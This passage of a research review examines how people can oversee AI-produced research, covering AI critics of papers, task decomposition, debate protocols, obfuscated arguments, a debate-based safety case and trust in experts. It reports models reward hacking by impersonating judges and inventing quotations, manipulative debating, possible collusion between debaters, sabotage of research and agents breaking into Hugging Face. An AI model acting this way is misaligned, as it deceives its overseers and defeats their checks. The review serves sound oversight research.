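The results also give some direct support for decomposition. On 896 harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when they first received a separate review of each design, with the concerns sorted by severity. Telling them that one design had a flaw also helped, and naming the kind of flaw improved their performance much further.

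Nobody can tell the reviewer of a real proposal what kind of flaw it has, but the reviewer could have a model search for each of the benchmark's eight kinds in turn. If each search raised a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, 34% of sound proposals would get at least one. That may be acceptable when a person can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but less so when dismissing it requires the same disputed judgement as before.

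### What AI reviewers find in finished papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated whether 2,960 criticisms of Nature-family papers were correct, important and supported by the evidence. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed each manuscript as agents that could also open its supplementary files and source code.

For GPT-5.2, 60.0% of criticisms passed on all three counts, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper. The other two models were about level with that reviewer. The three models' criticisms were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The models were limited to five criticisms per paper and people had no limit, so the models may have left out their weaker points.

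The scientists often praised the models for tedious work that people tend to skip. GPT-5.2 compared the equations in one physics paper with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two methods the researchers had used. The scientist who assessed that review was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long.

Scientists most often complained that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. They also left 37 comments about criticisms that called something missing when the paper contained it. One criticism from Claude Opus 4.5 was that a study of future air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described a correction for that bias. The researchers attribute such mistakes to agents reading more files than fit in their context and then working from summaries. An AI critic can therefore lack context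 too, and a person who wants to confirm that something is missing has to search the whole paper.

The study's overlap figures, 21.0% between AI reviewers and 3.1% between human ones, are the percentages of pairs of criticisms that match, so they depend partly on the length of the reviews. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human ones about nine. One shared criticism is one pair in 16 when two reviews make four each, but one in 81 when they make nine each. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, however, because multiplying out the averages suggests that two AI reviews still shared a much larger proportion of their criticisms than two human reviews did.

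Of the human criticisms, 83.0% concerned a part of the paper that at least one of three AI reviewers also criticised, but only 46.3% matched an objection the AI reviewers made. On a benchmark the researchers built from 78 of the papers, GPT-5.4 raised only 26.6% of the human criticisms that scientists had judged correct, important and well supported. Yet 93.8% of its own criticisms met that standard, according to an AI judge that agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with each other. People who work with such a critic will learn that its criticisms are nearly always right, and may then wrongly conclude that a paper is sound if the critic finds no problems.

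Human reviewers also miss a lot. In the main study, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of another's points, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%, so a single reviewer finding no problems is weak evidence that the research is sound.

### Researchers working with a chatbot

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied researchers who had a general chatbot instead of a list of criticisms, which is a narrower kind of help. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science study with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and suggest further statistical checks.

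Human-only teams used no AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to put everything through ChatGPT and promise not to look at the article, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

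The experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do. ChatGPT also often couldn't run the original code itself. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a newer system that writes code, runs it and returns any errors or mismatched results to the model for another attempt, so the model doesn't have to rely on its own judgement to find mistakes.

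Running the code can show that it produces the published numbers, but not that it is correct. Brodeur and colleagues deliberately included studies they knew had coding errors, and they had reproduced the selected results from every study beforehand.

The AI-assisted teams' result may be of more lasting interest. They found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, even though they could have ignored ChatGPT and worked the same way. This difference is statistically significant, but the differences in minor errors could be due to chance. The AI-assisted teams may have relied too much on poor advice or, as Brodeur and colleagues suggest, may have felt less responsible for the outcome.

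Saunders and colleagues found that AI assistance improved people's results, but the readers in that study received specific criticisms of a short text and could check each one against it. The social science teams had to decide what to ask and which answers to check. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the comparison doesn't establish why the results differed. Still, it suggests that an assistant is safer to use when people can easily confirm everything it supplies.

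### When correct parts don't add up

Splitting a judgement helps only if people can judge the parts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the 2018 proposals assume a single person can answer each smaller question clearly and correctly. In safety research, some of those questions remain hard. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to whether a new model is scheming. Experts who disagree about this may also disagree about each of its parts. In TASTE, different expectations about the world were the most common cause of disagreement between safety researchers.

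Recombining the answers is a separate problem. Suppose a proposal will succeed only if four things are true, and the assistants correctly estimate that each has an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true depends on how they are related:

- If they are independent, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.
- If they all depend on one assumption and are true or false together, it is 80%.
- If no two of them can be false at once, it is 20%.

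All four estimates are correct in every case, yet the right conclusion varies by a factor of four. It depends on how the questions are linked, and an assistant that answers only one of them can't supply that information. Deductive proofs don't have this problem, because valid steps from true premises always lead to a true conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods handle deductive arguments but have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain, related estimates into an overall safety assessment.

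A flaw can also lie in how two parts relate. Assistants that divide up the deception study's logs could miss the link between the crashes and the decision to exclude them, just as human reviewers could.

### Blind spots that critics share

Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write answers and to criticise them, so that the critic would have access to whatever the author knew. The critic would also have the same gaps in its knowledge. Using several critics helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. If each critic finds 80% of the errors in a report and their misses are independent, three critics together miss 0.8%. But if a tenth of the errors are of a kind that none of them can recognise, three critics miss slightly more than 10%, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

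The *Tampered ML* results suggest that even models from different companies fail on many of the same cases. Ebadian and colleagues counted how many of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 solved each pair, and their counts imply that the three models solved 69% of pairs on average. If the models' mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed on about 53 of the 1,858 pairs, but they all failed on 290.

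Human checkers examined a sample of the pairs that all three models had failed and judged a third of them ambiguous or invalid. If that share holds for all 290, about 190 valid pairs remain. Many of these may be difficult pairs that a fourth model would also fail. Even so, on these pairs a reviewer could not have relied on one critic to catch what another missed.

Training an automated researcher to get past a critic leaves the mistakes the critic misses, just as training on human approval leaves the mistakes people miss. Something similar can happen without training. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that fixed tests can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can query them and adapt. They cite controlled studies in which changes to a manuscript improved an AI reviewer's verdict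 without improving the scientific evidence.

### What incomplete help can still achieve

Rejecting bad work is easier than approving good work because it doesn't require putting the separate parts back together. If a proposal depends on four things and a person confirms that one of them is false, the proposal fails, however the other three are related. A critic with many blind spots can still supply that one objection. In the experiment with hidden flaws, readers would have missed 73 of 100 flaws alone and 55 with the critic, about a quarter fewer. That reduction is well worth having when sorting routine proposals, but 55 missed flaws would still be far too many for a safety assessment.

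Assistants can also free up time for the questions that people have to judge themselves, even though they don't make those questions easier. If they cut the reading on the probe proposal from 400 hours to ten, the reviewer can spend a few days on the disputed question of whether small models resemble large ones, perhaps by talking to experts who disagree.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. AI critics are also improving. In *Tampered ML*, stronger models generally did better on every kind of flaw, and giving a model more time to reason raised its accuracy, with diminishing returns.

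Researchers can study the problem of combining related answers, which better critics alone won't solve, without first agreeing on what good alignment research looks like. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents predict sets of correlated events. For example, an agent might estimate the chance of a particular outcome in each of several related elections, and the chance that all of those outcomes occur. Anyone can then check the forecasts against the results without expert judgement, and over many such sets the errors will show whether an agent is treating related events as independent.

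## Debate before a human judge

When an AI critic objects to a piece of research, the reviewer has to judge alone whether the objection is right. *Debate* adds a second model trained to answer it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other in front of a person, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

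Both models see the question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. Training rewards each model for winning, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

In one of the paper's examples, two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only that last point. Neither model lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. A model that switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded.

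The possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single branch of it. If both debaters choose their strongest moves, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a weak Go player can learn which of two professionals is better by watching them play and counting the score. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

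### A debate over one claim in a long report

In the earlier deception study, an agent reported that a training method had cut deceptive answers from 12% to 4%, but the agent had excluded nine crashed runs, out of 60 total, from the average. Suppose two copies of a capable model debate the claim before the reviewer, who has read neither the report nor the logs. Both copies can search everything.

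The defender states the result. The challenger replies that it covers only 51 of the 60 runs and that the improvement disappears when the other nine are included. The defender answers that those nine failed for technical reasons, and quotes the agent's notes. The challenger then quotes the log line showing that the runs failed because the model's answers were too long. It adds that the answers from before each crash are still in the log, and that at least 60% of them are deceptive. The defender puts the figure below 20%.

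If all the runs were the same size, the nine crashed ones would have to average about 57% deceptive answers to bring the overall rate back to 12%. If they averaged 20%, the overall rate would be 6.4%, and the method would still have roughly halved deception. The judge can open the log, confirm the quoted line and read 20 of the saved answers, chosen at random. About 12 of them should be deceptive if the challenger is right, and at most about four if the defender is right.

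The agent that wrote the report had no reason to think about the crashes again, but the challenger does, because it can win only by finding something wrong. Debate also helps when a reviewer suspects that a report lacks an obvious comparison, because a defender can quote the comparison if the report includes it.

The same narrowing could work for software. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute that starts with a large code change and narrows to one function, then to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

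### What debate can settle in theory

To study debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Which questions this judge can settle depends on who helps it.

| Arrangement | Class of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge works alone | P | Does 83 × 97 equal 8,051? |
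| One model supplies an answer with evidence | NP | Does 8,051 have a factor other than 1 and itself? |
| Two perfect debaters take many turns | PSPACE | Who wins a game of Go with a limit on its length? |

With one model, the judge accepts if there is evidence *x* that passes the check. With two models and one turn each, the defender wins only if there is a statement *x* that the judge still accepts for every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

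The judge can settle disputes about material too long to read because each round can halve the part in dispute. Suppose the defender claims that exactly nine lines in a million-line log record a crash, and the challenger disagrees. The defender has to give a separate count for each half of the log, and the two counts must add up to nine. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the challenger disputes that half. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single line, which the judge reads. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers in a range too large to check number by number.

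The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge gets the final step right. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The proof also doesn't show whether training would produce perfect debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theory should focus on learning instead.

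### Flaws that neither side can find

Halving works only if the challenger knows which half is wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people and described a way for a dishonest debater to win. Such a debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find, which Barnes and Christiano called an *obfuscated argument*.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but finding its factors can take vastly longer. Suppose the defender claims that such a number is prime and splits the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. The defender can do this without knowing where the factors are. The challenger knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false but doesn't know which. If just one is false, a random choice will find it one time in a thousand.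 Otherwise, the judge sees a true statement and sides with the defender.

In this example the challenger could show the judge the quick test instead. Research questions rarely have such a test, and a judge who rejected every long argument would also reject correct ones. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification, which splits questions in a similar way.

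Requiring the defender to write out every step in a form people can check would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument may be impossibly long even when the model's own reasoning is short.

### Protocols that limit the challenger's work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose a debate in which one AI writes out its whole argument, another challenges one step, and a person checks only that step. They prove that the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

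One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender excludes a study and predicts that 75% of people would agree that the study has a clear flaw. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. Measuring that share to within ten percentage points would take about 70 raters.

The general guarantee requires many more human judgements. The number depends on K, which measures how strongly the final answer can change when individual judgements change slightly. With K equal to 1, the paper's protocol calls for about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one disputed step. The theorem shows only that this number is the same for short and very long arguments, so a practical version would have to use far fewer samples.

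The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right, apart from random variation. People check a few steps during training. After that, they are trusting the two models, because no person judges the debates and the developer accepts the defender's output unless the challenger objects.

A second approach also splits the claim but changes the challenger's task. In the 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a *prover* splits the claim into parts and an *estimator* gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

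With the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each of the thousand ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. The estimates are consistent with a factor somewhere in the ranges, so the estimator wins, and a flaw that neither side can find now counts against the prover.

Some correct arguments also fail. Even if the number is prime, the estimator can assign 99.9% to the claim about each range. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little for the prover to exploit, but together the errors are enough to undermine the conclusion. The protocol therefore works only for claims that have at least one *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the probabilities of its parts. An honest prover with a stable argument can beat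 any estimator. An honest estimator with comparable computing power can beat a dishonest prover on average, whether or not the argument is stable.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) strengthened the guarantee so that it holds for each question, not just on average over many. In their example, a social science paper written by an AI agent treats a statistical assumption as justified because most published studies support it, and the defender claims that two-thirds of them do. If no more than half do, at least a quarter of the studies on the defender's list don't belong there. A challenger who checks one of them at random has at least a one in four chance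 of catching a false claim, and ten independent checks would catch one at least 94% of the time. If the defender claims only 50 studies out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority. The challenger can then object that the claim is too sensitive, and the defender loses.

The savings grow when each study's claims are split again in the same way. With three levels of 99 claims each, a full check would cover about 970,000 claims. A single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, so about 190 debates would find one 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, so further progress requires assumptions about how people judge. Their protocol also needs everyone to agree in advance how the smaller claims support the larger one. If most of the published studies share a mistake, a debate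 about whether most of them support the assumption will reach the wrong answer even if every step is correct.

Researchers are also looking for methods that don't need an opponent. In ordinary mathematics, a checker can verify any PSPACE claim by questioning a single untrusted prover, but this does not hold in general when steps depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies single-prover methods in which the checker asks for only a small share of the human judgements the full computation would need.

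### Experiments with a text the judge can't see

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each picture, which the debaters could reveal but not change. When the debaters chose six pixels for the judge to see, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Later experiments replaced the picture with a story that only the debaters could read. In the best known, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), a program marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the story. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

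The benefit shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude from this earlier work that some of the gain comes from debaters finding the relevant passage rather than from better checking. Similarly, in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study of weak AI judges, which also covered mathematics, code and logic, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when no text was hidden from the judge.

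That is encouraging for reviewers who lack only context, because they need help finding the right passage. But the stories were short enough to read in one sitting, and the answer to a question about a story is usually somewhere in the text. A week of an agent's logs is far longer, and the evidence against the agent's conclusion may be spread over several places.

### Experiments in which AI judges see everything

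Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming and logic problems in which the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A critic stated whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the model that wrote the answer defends it unopposed. They scored judges by averaging how well they recognised right answers and how well they recognised wrong ones. Scores were about 14 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of five pairs of debater and judge, and not significantly different for the other two.

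Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from one independent critique. These experiments therefore support AI critics more than the step-by-step narrowing that makes debate powerful in theory.

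Debate may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the model argued alone, it learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

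With a critic trained alongside it, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two results. The stability is probably more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. Instructions to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the critic was rewarded more for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic regularly invented quotations from the solution. A text search would catch these, so it makes sense to check quotations automatically instead of leaving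 this to the judge. Kenton and colleagues haven't tested debate on fuzzy tasks, where they expect a judge to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk.

### How people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic airliners. In the basic debate experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

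The improvement is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because people who guessed the second time would have reached 50%. Carro and colleagues had balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in this experiment, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more.

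When the judges were AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who plans to replace human judges with cheaper models would need to test each one.

Style can also help the wrong side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. Both debaters had to stick to the facts of the story, but in most debates one of them used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards the debater who used it by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that debater was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen manipulation might have less effect.

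Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may partly reflect which stories were easier. The two figures average 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The judges could not look anything up. Those who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though they may have been more careful readers anyway.

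*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes a related theoretical point that a debate can establish a true statement and still leave the judge with an interpretation a debater chose for its own purposes. For example, the challenger in the deception study could prove that nine runs crashed and let the judge assume that someone had hidden them.

None of these experiments asked people to judge a debate about a real research report, with its code and logs. Carro and colleagues used scientific topics but asked about settled facts. Liu and colleagues name scientific work as an important next setting for testing debate.

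### How far debate closes the context gap

Debate can replace a reading of the whole record only if the judge can confirm what the debaters quote. Irving and colleagues say debate works only if the debaters can't lie about the material they reveal. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters arguing about COVID-19 had to give a web address with any evidence they highlighted. For an agent's logs, software could record every action as it happens and store the record where the agent can't edit it. A debater could still quote a real line misleadingly, but its opponent could quote the surrounding lines.

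The challenger also has to raise the right objection. If it is a copy of the model that wrote the report, it may also treat the crashes as unimportant. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Using a challenger from another developer would make both problems less likely, although models from different companies also share blind spots. A judge who hears no serious objection therefore knows only that this challenger found none or withheld one.

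Finally, the dispute has to end in something the judge can check. The dispute about the crashed runs ends with 20 answers the judge can read. A debate about the proposal for a deception probe would soon reach the question of whether small models resemble large ones. Two debaters could present the best evidence on each side in an hour, which would save the judge a lot of reading, but the judge would still have to decide a question that experts disagree about.

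The same happens with the ten papers that share an untested theory. A good challenger would point out the shared theory, and a judge could confirm from ten quotations that every paper relies on it. The judge would still need to decide how likely the theory is to be wrong, and the papers don't state that probability. Debate therefore doesn't solve the problem of combining related evidence, though Bowkis and colleagues think it may find the one flaw that defeats an argument.

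### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train the agent through debate to make it honest, and would continue the training while the agent was in use. The argument has four main claims:

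- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
- The work it does can tolerate some errors.

Kenton and colleagues' results give the first claim some support in mathematics, where both debaters improved early in training and then levelled off. A model might also hold back by never trying certain strategies during training, so that they can't be rewarded or discouraged. *Can we trust the judge* explains that the safety case proposes training one debater against an opponent that no longer changes, so that the debater being trained keeps looking for flaws a human judge might miss.

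The second claim is currently the hardest to defend. It requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, and the theoretical solutions apply only to claims whose arguments are stable or that a person could check in full. It also requires judges who reward honesty, but the judges in Liu and colleagues' study rewarded manipulative style, and the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment won by exploiting its judge until they limited the length of the critic's output.

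Continued training is meant to secure the third claim, so the developer has to keep running and judging debates for as long as it uses the agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to a system's whole life. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards from the design stage onwards, whereas AI developers tend to write one to justify a finished system.

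The fourth claim limits what the argument can cover. If an agent completes a thousand routine research tasks and is dishonest in ten of them, later work may expose the false results before they do much harm. But a single false result could ruin an assessment of whether the next model is safe to release. The safety case also concerns honesty, and the agent in the deception study left out the crashed runs in good faith, so training it to be more honest would not have prevented the omission.

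## What trust can rest on when the work itself is not read

Debates, critics and audits all leave some research that nobody examines. People often accept unexamined work from one another, and philosophers have studied when this is reasonable. They had human experts in mind, so not everything they say applies to AI systems.

### Good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) admits that he believes smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence, and that he lacks the mathematics even to read the case for relativity. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, because the expert is competent and has done the necessary inquiry. Asking a second expert about the first only lengthens the chain of trust, which must still end with someone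 who has the evidence if it is to be sound.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. The team then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events involving charmed particles. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows the result.

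An AI company that relies on thousands of agents is in a similar position, since nobody there has all the evidence. But in the physics team, people did every part of the work and could explain it to a colleague who had doubts. In an automated project, the chain may end in an agent's working context, which no person has read and the agent may have partly replaced with summaries.

Hardwig also points out that laypeople have good reason to care about an expert's motives. Fellow experts can test a biased colleague's argument and will find the bias, but a layperson can only ask whether the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is protecting colleagues. Similarly, the less of an AI system's work reviewers can check, the more they need to know about what the system is trying to do.

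Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence that the expert's conclusion is true. Almassi rejects this claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, though he accepts that people depend on experts. If Almassi is right, a reviewer can weigh an expert's opinion like other evidence, by asking how much more likely the expert would be to hold it if it were true than if it were false.

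### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) studies how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. The novice could use five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't judge the premises of an expert's argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this a fallible sign of expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. From a language model, they are almost no evidence of expertise, since models write just as fluently when they are wrong. An unanswered objection is still informative if the other side was able and willing to respond.

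Agreement from other experts helps less than it seems to, because a second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand of them add no evidence, because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong.

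Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a research method is sound. An AI system approves 90% of sound methods and 30% of unsound ones, and it approves this one. That makes the odds three to one that the method is sound. What a second approval adds depends on where it comes from:

| Illustrative second opinion | Chance it agrees if the first is right | Chance it agrees if the first is wrong | Probability that the method is sound after both approve |
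|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75% |
| A copy that always agrees | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| A copy that agrees 80% of the time, right or wrong | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| A system that shares some of the first one's mistakes | 90% | 60% | 82% |
| An equally reliable system with independent mistakes | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The third row matters for AI because copies of a model don't always give the same answer, and chance differences between them are not enough to make their agreement informative. Real copies probably fall between the third and fourth rows. If one copy misreads a log by accident, another may not, so their agreement is some evidence against accidental slips. It is no evidence against a mistake that both would make because they have the same weights.

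Goldman says a second expert can be partly independent by doing a separate experiment, or by looking for objections the first expert never considered and finding that none succeeds. A second AI system that reruns the code or searches the logs for excluded runs would be more independent in this sense than one that reads the final report and approves it.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award a degree certify that the holder has mastered the methods and facts they accept. The closest equivalents for AI are benchmark scores and outside evaluations. A physics degree is also some evidence of skills the examiners didn't test, since people with the tested skills usually have the others. Tested and untested skills go together less reliably in AI models. Two models can score equally on an index of benchmarks but differ greatly on real work, as Epoch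 found with GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

Bias is often easier for a novice to discover than incompetence. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can take into account who sponsored a study without knowing any oncology. AI developers have a similar interest in research that finds their next model safe. The biases of a model that writes research reports are much harder to discover, because its training may have rewarded reports that people liked, and there is no equivalent of a funding statement to disclose this.

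Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2001, a novice had no way to check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. Someone whose claims keep turning out to be right once other people can check them probably has knowledge that others lack. Novices rarely have access to such a record, but they are better off with AI, because a developer can give a model thousands of tasks in a day and mark the results.

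But some claims never become easy to check, or do so too late, such as the claim that a powerful model isn't scheming.

### Whether good results on checkable tasks carry over

A track record on tasks that people can check helps them judge a model's work on other tasks only if the model performs similarly on both. Carlsmith describes how to gather evidence about this. Suppose people can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They train a model on problems of difficulty one and see how well it does on difficulty two. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that training on problems they can mark will also help with those they can't.

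This reasoning is more convincing when the tasks differ only in difficulty. Judging whether a research programme is promising is a different kind of task from proving a theorem, and a model could have an excellent record on theorems and poor judgement about research. There is also reason to expect the record to overstate a model's wider abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure.

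A reviewer also needs to know whether the model will use its abilities as intended. Pachocki calls this kind of generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because models encounter situations less like their training as they become more capable. Developers mainly use two kinds of training to make models behave well, and Pachocki sees a weakness in each.

One basis for trust is training that rewards good conduct while the model learns to achieve goals. Usually, another AI compares the model's actions with a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

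The other is to have the model learn from texts that exemplify good values. Later training on very hard goals can undermine this. The model may still sound principled in its reasoning, but it bends the principles to reach the goal.

Research at Anthropic has produced both hopeful and discouraging evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

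By December, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that good conduct can carry over to a very different situation, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. For a reviewer, the most important result may be that training on cases like those in the test raised the score without improving conduct elsewhere. Someone who saw only the score couldn't have known this. The separate audits exposed the problem, but they too covered only situations that people could set up and judge.

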